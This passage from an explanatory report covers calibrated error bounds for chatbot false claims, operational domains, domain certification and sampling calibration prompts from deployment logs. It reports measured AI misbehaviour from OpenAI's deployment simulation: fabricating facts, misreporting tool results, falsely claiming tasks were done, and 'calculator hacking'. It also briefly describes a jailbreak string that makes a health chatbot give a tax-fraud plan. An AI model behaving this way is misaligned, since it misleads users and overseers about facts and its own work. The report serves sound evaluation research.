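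With the GPT-4 data, the share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was large on the maths problems. The scorers that held up were small entailment models, which judge whether the reference text supports a claim, but they kept far fewer of the true claims. When Chen and colleagues switched to a small Llama model, the share often missed the target on all three datasets, and the entailment scorers also did worse. They conclude that developers should collect calibration data with the same generator and scorer they will deploy.

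The model changed in this experiment, not the questions, which came from the same three datasets throughout. The result therefore says nothing direct about users' prompts. Nor can it isolate the effect of the model, because other things changed as well:

- Humans had labelled the calibration answers, while OpenAI's GPT-5-nano labelled the test answers. On 200 biography claims, it agreed with two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, and the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. One disputed claim is enough to change whether a whole answer counts as correct.
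- Qwen3-4B answered with a reference text, whereas GPT-4 had answered without one.
- Chance also plays a part. With 50 representative items and a 90% target, the achieved coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so one small shortfall would mean little. Repeated shortfalls across datasets and models are harder to explain this way.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues made the test answers worse by replacing 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each answer with false ones written by GPT-5-nano. They kept a false claim only if the model, when asked, classified it as one it might have produced. The calibration data contained no inserted claims.

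The share of fully correct answers fell sharply as the proportion of planted claims rose. On the maths problems it fell rapidly even at 10%. Replacing 10% of the claims in an answer with ten true ones plants one false claim, and the whole answer fails if that claim isn't removed. Very strict targets recovered some of the loss but deleted many more true claims. The planted claims resemble confident errors, which can get past a threshold set on hard questions where the model tends to guess. The experiment doesn't measure how often such errors occur in real traffic.

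Chen and colleagues then planted false claims in the calibration data too, while holding the test answers at 25%. With only 10% in calibration, coverage stayed well below the target. With 25% in both, it returned to the target, and with 50% in calibration the filter became overly strict. But matching the two raised the threshold so far that many more answers came out empty, especially on the maths problems. Empty answers count as correct, so the bound held even though the system became much less useful. A representative calibration set makes the promised error rate accurate, but it doesn't make the scorer better at separating convincing falsehoods from true claims.

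### The same model with different serving settings

Coverage can also fall when both the model and the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision to save memory, and temperature, which here rescales the model's probabilities. Operators often change these settings for cost or policy reasons. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely option, and a high one spreads it out. They tested twelve combinations, using three levels of precision and four temperatures.

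They tested eight small language models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, so the output was a set of answer options, as with the image classifier, instead of filtered text. In the main experiment, every model ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. They calibrated once with those settings and once with each of the other eleven combinations of precision and temperature, always for 90% coverage. The table gives averages over the eight models.

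| Benchmark | Matched settings | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

On MMLU-Pro, the error rate averaged 36% and reached 49% in the worst case, against a promised 10%. A larger calibration set would not have helped, because each threshold already came from 2,500 questions, enough to keep chance variation in coverage below one percentage point.

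Doula and Mühlhäuser do not offer a theory that predicts the size of the losses, but part of the cause is probably that temperature changes the score, which is one minus the probability of the correct option. Suppose the model favours a wrong option. The correct one might get 5% at a high temperature, for a score of 0.95, and 0.1% at a low temperature, for a score of 0.999. A threshold of 0.96, set at the high temperature, would include the correct option in the first case and drop it in the second, even if the model ranked the options the same way in both.

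A developer could easily mistake the failure for an improvement. The smallest Qwen model returned an average of 7.8 options per MMLU-Pro question with matched settings and 4.3 with mismatched ones. The shorter lists look more useful, and without labels the developer can't see that many of them are missing the right answer.

Calibrating on a mixture of all twelve settings did not solve the problem either, with average coverage on MMLU-Pro of only 0.686. The mixture would have suited a service that used all twelve in the same proportions, but this one used a single setting. Likewise, a calibration set that includes many kinds of question represents user prompts only if the proportions also match.

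These results come from models with at most about 7 billion parameters, tested on tasks with fixed options. Larger models and open-ended answers could be more or less sensitive. Still, the experiment isolates one cause more cleanly than Chen and colleagues' experiment does, because the questions, labels and trained model stayed the same throughout.

### When a mismatch makes the bound too cautious

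A mismatch raises coverage whenever $Q(r \le t)$ is larger than $P(r \le t)$. If traffic in the earlier example were 95% common questions and 5% obscure ones, the error rate would be 5.5% instead of 10%. The promise of "at most 10%" would be true, but the filter would be stricter than necessary.

Barber and colleagues show that the same kind of distance limits the gain in coverage as well as the loss, and point out that one cannot predict the direction without further assumptions. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's results on DBpedia-14, for example, average coverage under the same eleven mismatches rose from 0.908 to 0.946 for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, but fell from 0.900 to 0.795 for a Qwen model with 3 billion.

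In an experiment with logged conversations, a mismatch also made the error rate lower than promised. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes software that keeps AI agents within a spending limit by predicting the length of each reply and adding a calibrated margin. Besanson tested the margin on ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. When calibration and test conversations came from a random split, coverage (the share of cases in which costs stayed within the predicted limit) was within half a percentage point of the target. When the margin was calibrated on short conversations and applied to long ones, coverage was 98.8% against a target of 90%, so the system would have refused work it could afford.

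### The missing experiment

Besanson's test used real conversations for both calibration and testing, and it concerned cost rather than whether answers were true. The most direct test for a chatbot would set a threshold on a curated question set and then measure the error rate on logged user prompts. A search of research preprints found no such experiment, though one may have been published elsewhere. Without it, nobody can say how much coverage is typically lost, or even whether it usually falls.

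Most studies test an error bound on the same dataset they used to set the threshold. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), a study of conformal factuality, labelled 60 questions for each combination of model and benchmark, split them at random into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and repeated the split 100 times. Random splitting makes the two halves exchangeable. The procedure can show how many claims survive at each target, but not what happens when the questions come from a different source.

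Researchers generally acknowledge this limit. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists hand-picked benchmark sets as one case where exchangeability can fail. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) recommends using its method with calibration data from the target domain, and calls relaxing the exchangeability assumption an open problem. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses systems that are calibrated on benchmarks while user behaviour keeps changing, and warns that coverage often falls short in such cases, but its experiments use MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Other studies find failures when group shares, prompt templates or datasets change, but they don't test on users' prompts either.

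The missing experiment could be small. Suppose the filter promises an error rate of 10% but the true rate in traffic is 19%, as in the example of a changed mix. A sample of 100 labelled answers to randomly chosen user prompts would then contain 16 or more errors about 80% of the time, compared with 4% if the true rate were 10%. The experimenter would need to keep the model, settings, scorer and labeller the same, and also label a batch of unused questions from the curated set. If errors were too common in that batch as well, the cause would be an unlucky calibration set, not the change of prompts.

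*FactBench* (2024) contains 1,000 prompts from the LMSYS-Chat-1M logs whose answers people can check for factual accuracy, but it selects prompts partly by how often strong models gave wrong or inconclusive answers. A test on FactBench would show whether a threshold set on curated data holds up on difficult real questions, but it would not measure the error rate users experience. Measuring that rate would take a random sample of factual prompts from the logs and someone to check the answers.

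## Whether a domain of use can be stated for a general-purpose system

An error rate always applies to some population of prompts, so anyone who promises one has to specify that population. Makers of self-driving vehicles routinely state an operational domain, the set of conditions in which a safety claim is meant to hold. People disagree about whether a chatbot can have an operational domain, partly because some mean a language model and others mean a product built on it.

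### What an operational domain does for a vehicle

The term "operational design domain" comes from standard J3016 by SAE International, an engineering society. DGITM's *Vehicles and automated transport systems* (2022), a French government paper, quotes the definition as the conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to operate, including limits on environment, place and time, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) then gave manufacturers, regulators and insurers a common way to classify and write down these conditions.

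The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires the manufacturer to set the conditions that define the vehicle's domain. These include rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, type of road and, where relevant, geographical area. The vehicle must recognise whether the conditions hold, respond when one of them fails, and anticipate leaving the domain. At the boundary it must stop safely and warn the operator, if there is one. The University of York's guidance on safety arguments uses the same elements, and also allows the vehicle to hand control back to a human driver. If developers can't show that the vehicle is safe enough within the domain, they may have to narrow it.

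A domain is defined for one use of a vehicle. The EU regulation treats a shuttle in a fixed area, a trip between two hubs and automated parking as separate cases. A proposed change to UN guidance, listed on GlobalAutoRegs as *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, replaces "the ADS" (automated driving system) with "an ADS feature" in the text about operating outside the domain. A car that can park itself has no domain for motorways until somebody builds and tests a motorway driving feature.

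### What a free-text assistant lacks

A vehicle's operating conditions are fairly few, and instruments can measure most of them. Software around an assistant can also measure some conditions, such as the prompt's length and language, whether it has an attachment, and the account's country. But false answers depend more on whether the subject is obscure, whether the question rests on a popular misconception, and whether a pasted document contains an error, and nothing measures these directly. A classifier can guess the topic, with some mistakes.

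It is also harder to anticipate when a language model will leave its domain of use. A self-driving car's map shows where the motorway ends, whereas a conversation can move from recipes to chest pain in one message.

Stopping is easier for an assistant than for a car. It can decline immediately or give the user a phone number. Declining can be harmful, for example when someone describes an overdose, but it is a workable equivalent of pulling over. The assistant mainly lacks a reliable way to tell when to decline.

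### Four questions to ask of a domain statement

A statement that is going to support a calibrated bound has to answer four questions:

- Can somebody decide whether a new prompt belongs to the domain?
- Does the statement fix how often each kind of prompt occurs?
- Can an outsider audit it?
- Does it survive users who seek out failures?

Even a very good list of conditions doesn't specify how often each one occurs, which can affect the measured accuracy. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a picture classifier that is better at cats than at dogs. Two testers check whether it reaches a promised accuracy of 90%. One uses mostly cat pictures and measures 94%, while the other uses mostly dog pictures and measures 86%, although both stay within the domain of cat and dog pictures.

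Wiesbrock's remedy is to add probabilities to the domain. The modeller states how often each condition occurs and how the conditions depend on each other, and an algorithm calculates the probability of each combination. Wiesbrock demonstrates this for automatic trains, where a modeller can list the weather, track and signal conditions. For an assistant, someone could write "30% questions about medicines, 20% about symptoms", but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data on four countries suggest that equal topic shares can hide quite different questions. The categories would have to be fine enough that the model's errors no longer depend on the mix of questions within each one, and nobody knows in advance how fine that is.

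### The case that no domain exists

A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt et al., 2024), a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, argues that it is practically impossible to construct an operational domain for such a model. The domain would have to describe the possible inputs systematically, and these models accept almost any input. Developers compare them on benchmarks instead. The paper adds that no collection of evidence could be sufficient, because the tasks and areas of application are unlimited.

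Other researchers share at least part of this view. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) say in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that safety is much harder to assure for language models than for other deep-learning systems because of their scale and increasingly broad abilities. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further, arguing in an abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as "artificial general intelligence" for safety. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes them describing current systems as "unscoped and thus unsafe".

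*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing applications built on language models, treats the gap between curated tests and live use as unavoidable.

These arguments defeat any attempt to describe the content of all possible prompts. A domain of "any text" excludes no prompts and doesn't specify how often each kind occurs, so it gives an auditor nothing to check.

However, a calibrated bound doesn't require a description of the prompts' content. The proof for conformal prediction assumes only exchangeability, so it applies even to prompts that nobody has managed to categorise. A pollster can likewise sample from a list of voters without cataloguing everything they might think.

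The argument from unknown uses is more serious. When users discover that an assistant can read blood-test results, next month's prompts will differ from this month's, and a bound calibrated on this month's prompts may fail. A developer therefore can't guarantee a bound for every future use of a model, but may still be able to guarantee one for a single product's users over a limited period. Mock and colleagues themselves explain how to define a domain for a single application.

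### Narrowing the product

Mock and colleagues recommend specifying an application's permitted inputs as precisely as possible. For example, a cake recipe is outside the domain of an assistant that troubleshoots internet connections. Their most precise example is a language model that reads a description of coin flips and works out which side is up. Its domain is texts with at most two flips, so anyone can check whether a text belongs by counting the flips.

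"Health questions" has no such sharp boundary. A deployer can create one by installing a gate, a program that scores each prompt and admits or rejects it, and defining the domain as whatever the gate admits. Suppose 700 of 1,000 prompts are about health, and the gate admits 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It admits 665 health prompts and 15 others, so about 2% of the admitted prompts are off-topic. These 15 belong to the domain as stated, but a calibration set of hand-picked health questions would miss them. The gate also rejects 35 health prompts, which may well be the ones with unusual phrasing.

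*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on language-model agents, proposes a fixed yes-or-no check at run time for whether the system is inside its domain, and argues that running outside the domain voids every later guarantee. Such a check doesn't control how often each kind of prompt occurs, so the mix of prompts can change while every prompt stays inside the domain. The paper also lists drift as an open problem, because the check itself may become unreliable when the inputs no longer resemble those used to certify the domain.

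Gates can also work on the output. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, describe a health chatbot that refuses to help with tax fraud until the user appends a string of odd characters, after which it supplies a five-point plan. Their method, VALID, limits the probability of such answers whatever the user types. It uses two models. A capable general model $L$ writes an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. A small guide model $G$, trained only on text from the intended domain, then calculates how probable $y$ is without seeing the prompt. If $y$ has $N$ tokens, VALID releases it only when

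$$L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\, G(y),$$

where the deployer chooses $k$. Otherwise it tries again, up to $T$ times in total, and then abstains.

The bound follows directly. On any one try, $L$ writes $y$ with probability $L(y \mid x)$, and VALID can release $y$ only if that probability is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$. Over $T$ tries, the probability of releasing $y$ is therefore at most

$$T \cdot 2^{kN}\, G(y).$$

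The prompt $x$ does not appear in this expression, so no prompt can raise the limit. The limit gives much weaker protection against short off-topic answers than against long ones. Suppose $k = 5$, $T = 1$ and the guide model gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of $2^{-8}$. The limit is then $2^{-150}$ for a 50-token answer and $2^{-15}$, or about 1 in 33,000, for a 5-token answer.

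In the medical experiment, $L$ was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and $G$ had 184 million parameters and was trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. The off-topic material was a set of general-knowledge questions with the medical ones removed. To keep the limit at or below $10^{-5}$ for every off-topic answer in the test data, VALID had to reject 15% of the medical answers. Without a gate, the model got 73.4% of the questions on a medical benchmark right. With the gate, it got 66.7% right and had the correct answer accepted, and this share fell to 47.7% with a limit of $10^{-10}$.

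The bound covers less than it may seem to:

- It applies to each off-topic answer separately. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about $10^{-9}$ for a service with 10 requests a second that can tolerate one off-topic response a year from its test set. That is roughly right for one particular answer. But if a million different off-topic answers each had a probability of $10^{-9}$, the total would be 0.1%, or some 315,000 responses a year.
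- Nobody can list every off-topic answer, so the deployer checks the limit on a finite collection of them.
- The guide model ignores the question. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer about tax returns, and a tax chatbot might also release it in answer to "How often should I shower?"
- It says nothing about whether an answer is true. Emde and colleagues warn that the guide model may not distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a wrong dose in ordinary medical prose could pass.

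Domain certification gives a deployer good evidence that an assistant stays on its subject. To bound the assistant's false claims, the deployer still needs a calibration set of answers collected with the certification gate switched on.

### Stating the intended use

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes operational domains for general-purpose models and argues that a domain need not cover every task at once. Aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for "generic" vehicles. Similarly, a developer who offers a general model in several fields should assess the risks of each intended use separately.

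Khlaaf's domain has five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and race, and the assets at stake. Assessors go through the combinations of these and record the hazards they find. For example, a skin-cancer classifier whose training data under-represents some groups may mistake a cancer on non-white skin for something benign.

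Khlaaf's headings are useful for finding kinds of users and failures that a calibration set ought to include. But Khlaaf wrote them to organise a risk assessment, not to sort incoming prompts. They also don't give frequencies, and Khlaaf places the likelihood of a hazard outside the paper's scope.

The EU's AI Act also relies on stated uses. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Mock and colleagues illustrate why regulators would want this with software for recognising people, which could switch on a porch light or help to drive a train. How much a mistake matters depends on the purpose. In the 2023 draft they describe, high-risk applications had to use representative data suited to their domain, while foundation models, which have no specific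 purpose, had separate duties. Offering such a model to the public as a chatbot could count as giving it a purpose, though possibly a very broad one.

A statement of purpose is the easiest kind to audit on paper, because an outsider can read it and compare it with the advertising. But the provider writes it, and users may never see it. A provider could declare that an assistant is "not for medical advice" and leave medical questions out of the calibration set while the assistant still answers thousands of them a day. The Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well. For a calibrated bound, it is safer to count a use as excluded only if the product declines it, just as a vehicle has to stop when it leaves its domain.

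### Naming the traffic instead of describing it

One can also define the domain as the traffic of one product in one period, without describing its content. The domain is then a finite list of logged prompts. It includes each kind of prompt as often as users sent it, even kinds that nobody has named.

OpenAI already estimates the behaviour of new models in a similar way. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations from an earlier deployment, remove identifying details, keep the opening part of each one and have the candidate model write the next response. They then estimate how often undesired behaviour will occur after release. They say that most existing evaluations cover too little, are unrepresentative, and are recognisable to the model as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating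 deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and attempts to provoke failures.

The method shows that a developer can define a test population by its source and get useful frequencies from it. But it concerns misbehaviour in general, so it doesn't show that a bound on false claims would carry over. Users in the old conversations were also replying to an older model, and might have continued differently with the new one.

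A domain of use limited to a range of dates excludes every prompt sent after that period, and those are the prompts a deployer wants to make promises about. Such a promise must therefore also assume that later traffic resembles the logged traffic, which nobody can verify from a single new prompt. A statistical test can flag prompts that look unfamiliar, but a prompt that looks familiar may still come from traffic whose mix has changed.

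*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) also starts from data, but uses it to derive a bounded set of operating conditions. Unlike a log, this set can be used to classify a new case as inside or outside the set, but it doesn't show how often each condition occurs.

Auditing is difficult too, because the provider holds the logs. Williams and colleagues found that simulations started from public chat datasets were still informative about misbehaviour rates in production. An outside researcher could therefore roughly check a provider's claim, but could not confirm that the provider sampled the stated traffic.

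### Users who look for failures

Some users of an assistant look for the prompts it handles worst, whereas rain doesn't get heavier because a camera handles it badly. Such users affect a bound in two ways.

A system's average error rate understates how often a user who keeps trying to get a false answer will succeed. If a system gives a false answer to 10% of prompts, ten independent tries produce at least one false answer 65% of the time. In practice the tries aren't independent, because the user chooses each prompt after seeing the last answer and gets better at drawing out false ones. These prompts are not exchangeable with a calibration set, so an error bound computed from that set doesn't apply to this user's chance of success.

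The other is that attackers can change the average. Emde and colleagues note that some attack strings work with a wide range of prompts and that users can share them. Suppose the error rate is 8% on ordinary prompts and 80% on attacks. If attacks are 0.1% of traffic during calibration, the overall error rate is just under 8.1%. If somebody then posts a working attack on a popular forum and attacks rise to 5% of traffic, the overall rate rises to 11.6%, above a promised limit of 10%, even though ordinary users behave as they did before.

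The claim is hard to restrict to honest users because a deployer cannot always tell from a prompt whether its sender is honest. A nurse, a novelist, a frightened parent and someone testing the safeguards can all ask how much paracetamol is fatal, in the same words. If the deployer removes every suspicious prompt from the calibration set, it also removes prompts from honest users, while the live system continues to answer both groups.

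A guarantee that holds for every possible prompt would avoid the problem. Domain certification can provide one against off-topic answers because its guide model doesn't take the prompt as input. The same approach can't guarantee that answers are correct, because correctness usually depends on the question.

For false claims, a deployer therefore has only an average that includes attacks at their past frequency, plus separate tests of how the system responds to deliberate attack. Those tests can reveal a failure, but not how often users will cause it. This may be acceptable for an accuracy claim, since a person who tricks an assistant into a false statement is seldom deceived by it. It is less acceptable if the false answer reaches other people, for instance through a screenshot or an automated report.

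### A health-information assistant

Suppose a public health service runs an assistant on its website for adults in the United Kingdom. With a gate, the domain statement could be:

> The assistant answers a prompt if it is in English, has no attachment, is under 4,000 characters, and scores at least 0.8 on version 3 of the health-topic classifier, which also reads the earlier turns. Otherwise it declines and shows a helpline number.

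A statement of intended use might read:

> The assistant gives adults in the United Kingdom general information about symptoms, medicines and health services. It is not for emergencies, diagnosis, or choosing a child's dose.

And the statistical version:

> The domain is every prompt, with its conversation context, that users sent to the assistant from 1 September to 30 November 2026, including attempts to make it fail.

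| | Gate | Intended use | Logged traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can membership be decided for a new prompt? | Yes, by running the gate | Only by judgement | Yes, but the answer is always no after 30 November |
| Are the frequencies fixed? | No | No | Yes, for those three months |
| Can an outsider audit it? | Yes, with access to the classifier | The wording, but not what users actually do | Only with access to the logs |
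| Does it survive users who seek out failures? | It blocks some off-topic attacks, but not on-topic ones | No, because it doesn't stop them | It counts attacks only at their past frequency |

A kind of message that parents really send shows the differences: "My four-year-old has swallowed two of my blood pressure tablets, is that dangerous?" The gate admits it because it is short, in English and clearly about health. The statement of intended use excludes it as an emergency, but the parent has probably not read that statement. The log includes such messages as often as parents sent them in autumn, perhaps a handful of times, so a random sample of a few hundred prompts might contain none.

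None of the three statements is enough for a bound on its own, but the service can combine them. It would use the intended purpose to decide what the gate should refuse, add a rule that sends suspected poisonings straight to an emergency line, and define the domain as the prompts that this exact gate admitted over a stated period. If the gate changes later, the service can run the new gate over the logged prompts and keep those it admits, provided the log includes the prompts that the old gate refused.

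For a gated product, the combined statement specifies which requests are in the domain and how often each kind occurred during the stated period. It still relies on later traffic being similar. For a health service, that assumption clearly holds only for a limited time, because a log from September to November contains few of the flu questions that arrive in January.

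## Drawing a calibration sample from deployment logs

The health service in the last example might have three months of logged prompts and enough money to label a few hundred answers. If it chooses those few hundred badly, the bound can fail for its users even though every prompt in the calibration set is real.

### The procedure

1. Name the population, meaning the prompts that the claim is about. Here, these are the prompts that the service's gate admits, including attempts to make the assistant fail.
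2. List the sampling frame, the conversations from which the service can actually draw. The frame may be smaller than the population, for instance because some users have opted out, and the service should write down what is missing.
3. Choose the time window, such as 1 September to 30 November 2026.
4. Draw at random from everything in the frame and window. Keep the dull, garbled and unanswerable prompts, because users send those too.
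5. Keep the conversation up to and including the sampled message, with any standing instructions, and delete everything after it.
6. Generate a new answer with the model and settings now in service. An answer in the log may come from an older model with different errors.
7. Label the new answer and compute its lowest safe cut-off.

Sampling single turns measures the share of answers that contain an error. Sampling conversations gives a two-message chat the same weight as a fifty-message one, and sampling users counts each person once.

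Drawing prompts at random from the log makes them exchangeable. *Design-based conformal prediction* (Wieczorek, 2023) takes this argument from survey statistics, which treats the list being sampled as fixed and only the draw as random. If the service draws 600 prompts at random and then one more, each of the 601 was equally likely to come last, however much the prompts in the log depend on each other. The service therefore doesn't have to assume anything about how people write. The guarantee covers a random prompt from the log, but extending it to next month's prompts still requires an assumption.

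Shortcuts in sampling can break exchangeability. To save reading time, the service might pick 60 users and label ten turns from each. Turns from one user resemble each other, so the 600 turns aren't exchangeable with a turn from someone new. The simplest remedy that Wieczorek describes is to keep one random turn per user. That leaves only 60 cases, and the bound then averages over users instead of turns.

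### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The best-documented example of this procedure is the deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, in which a candidate model answers logged prompts. The simulation forecasts misbehaviour rates without providing a conformal bound, but the team checked the forecasts against real traffic after release.

One study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments, roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The sampling frame excluded business accounts and conversations with attachments, among others. The study sampled user turns uniformly at random and used GPT-5 to grade the new responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or harmful treatment of users. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished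 a task.

The team finalized its GPT-5.4 forecasts before any member inspected the outcomes, but not entirely before the model's release. It registered a first version on 6 March 2026, before the release, and a revised version on 20 April, after improving the replay software. The team later corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival forecasts, which made its own method look worse by comparison.

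Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2's actual rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
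| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that separates the common ones from the rare ones will correlate strongly with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

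The data did not support the main hypothesis that the simulation would beat this naive forecast. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). It did better when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer than the naive forecast in 8 of 11 such categories.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation did better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but they don't treat this as confirmatory because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes. The result is modest evidence that ordinary traffic predicts error rates better than difficult prompts do.

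The simulation's forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched the web. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as the simulation predicted. The naive forecast would have been off by a factor of about three.

### Old prompts or an unfaithful replay

A forecast of this kind can go wrong because users' prompts have changed or because the replay differs from the live system. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on the prompts users had sent to GPT-5.4. Any gap between this replay and real GPT-5.4 traffic had to come from the replay environment. They then compared this replay with a replay of GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's prompts, where only the prompts differed.

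Old prompts caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold in any category. The largest errors came mostly from the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect these arose mainly because they generated responses with different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed. The two kinds of error can partly cancel, so a forecast can be accurate by luck.

The GPT-5.2 prompts were about 6 to 15 weeks older than the traffic they represented, so the 2.5-fold figure applies to a delay of a few months. If an estimate were off by that factor, a promised 4% error rate would actually be 10%. But even the most common misbehaviour in the study occurred in only about 0.3% of responses, and the rate of a more common problem, such as false claims, may well be more stable.

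The same comparison is useful before calibration. If the current model is already live, the service can replay a few thousand logged prompts and compare the new answers with the logged ones. If the new answers are noticeably longer, contain more claims or get lower support scores, the replay differs from the live system. This check needs no labels and costs much less than labelling 600 answers from a faulty replay.

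Replay is hardest when the model uses tools. If a question about vaccination clinics was asked in October and is replayed in December, the model retrieves December's web pages, a mismatch that no user faced. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff. A judge model, shown a real and a simulated continuation, at first labeled the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses.

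OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later use of the method on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The new model received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 42.6% of the time, so the replay was somewhat less convincing than before. According to the card, the results don't directly measure safety for outside users, whose traffic differs from that of OpenAI's staff.

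### How long the window should be

A service that receives 3,000 prompts a day logs 21,000 in a week, far more than it can afford to label. The length of the sampling period therefore hardly limits the sample size, and mainly determines which weeks of user behavior the sample reflects.

A very short sampling window can fall in an unusual week. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour rates weekly and found that they typically varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to the models' standing instructions during a deployment, rather than changes in users, may explain some of the variation.

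A long window includes more of these fluctuations, but its prompts are older. Williams and colleagues used long windows for breadth but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have served better.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures how quickly prompts change. It uses the MAUVE score to compare sets of 1,000 opening messages from English WildChat conversations collected between April 2023 and May 2024. MAUVE is close to 1 when two collections of text are very similar and close to 0 when they hardly overlap.

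| Comparison | Average MAUVE score |
|---|---|
| Random samples of all prompts | 0.96 |
| Light and heavy users, early and late adopters | 0.61 |
| Earlier and later prompts | 0.54 |
| Regions, such as California, Paris and Tokyo | 0.05 |

Prompts from two periods differed more the further apart the periods were. In a small set of examples that Seegmiller and Preum read themselves, later prompts tended to be longer and less casual than earlier ones, with more instructions about format. Heavy users often reused the same template.

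They also trained small models on one set of prompts and compared them with models trained on prompts from the target period, user group or region. Models trained on older prompts had a fairly small disadvantage, losing 44% of comparisons and winning 37%. Models trained on prompts from another user group or region lost about 88% and won at most 2%.

These results show that prompts change, but they don't measure how much coverage a calibrated threshold would lose. The regional gap may be partly an artefact. One of the published Paris examples is in French, despite the filter for English, and a few heavy users who send templated prompts could dominate a region's sample. Still, if regions differ even half as much as these results suggest, launching in a new country is a stronger reason to draw a new sample than a month having passed.

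A reasonable default is a window of several recent whole weeks, so that weekdays and weekends appear in their usual proportions. Shortening the window only partly reduces the age of the prompts, because they also age during labelling and while the threshold is in use. Suppose the window is 12 weeks, labelling takes 4, and the threshold is then used for 12. By the end, the average calibration prompt is 22 weeks old. Cutting the window to 2 weeks reduces this to 17, while keeping the 12-week window but redrawing the sample every 6 weeks reduces it to 16.

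### When a sample expires

When a service changes its model, settings or claim splitter, the old labels become useless. It can still keep the prompts, run them again and label the new answers.

The prompts in a calibration sample go out of date when users or their reasons for writing change. This can happen when the service adds a feature or opens to a new group, when a popular website links to it, or when flu season starts. No published study gives a general figure for how many weeks a sample stays current, so the service has to set a replacement date in advance and move it earlier after any such event.

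### Sampling some kinds of prompt more heavily

Suppose 70% of the health assistant's prompts concern symptoms, 25% medicines and 5% pregnancy. A random sample of 600 would contain about 30 prompts about pregnancy, too few to estimate the error rate on them precisely. The service can instead divide the log into these three groups, called strata, and label 200 answers from each. If the true error rate on pregnancy questions were 50%, the standard error of its estimate would fall from about 9 percentage points to 3.5.

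The sample now contains far too many pregnancy questions, so each label needs a weight equal to its stratum's share of traffic divided by its share of the sample:

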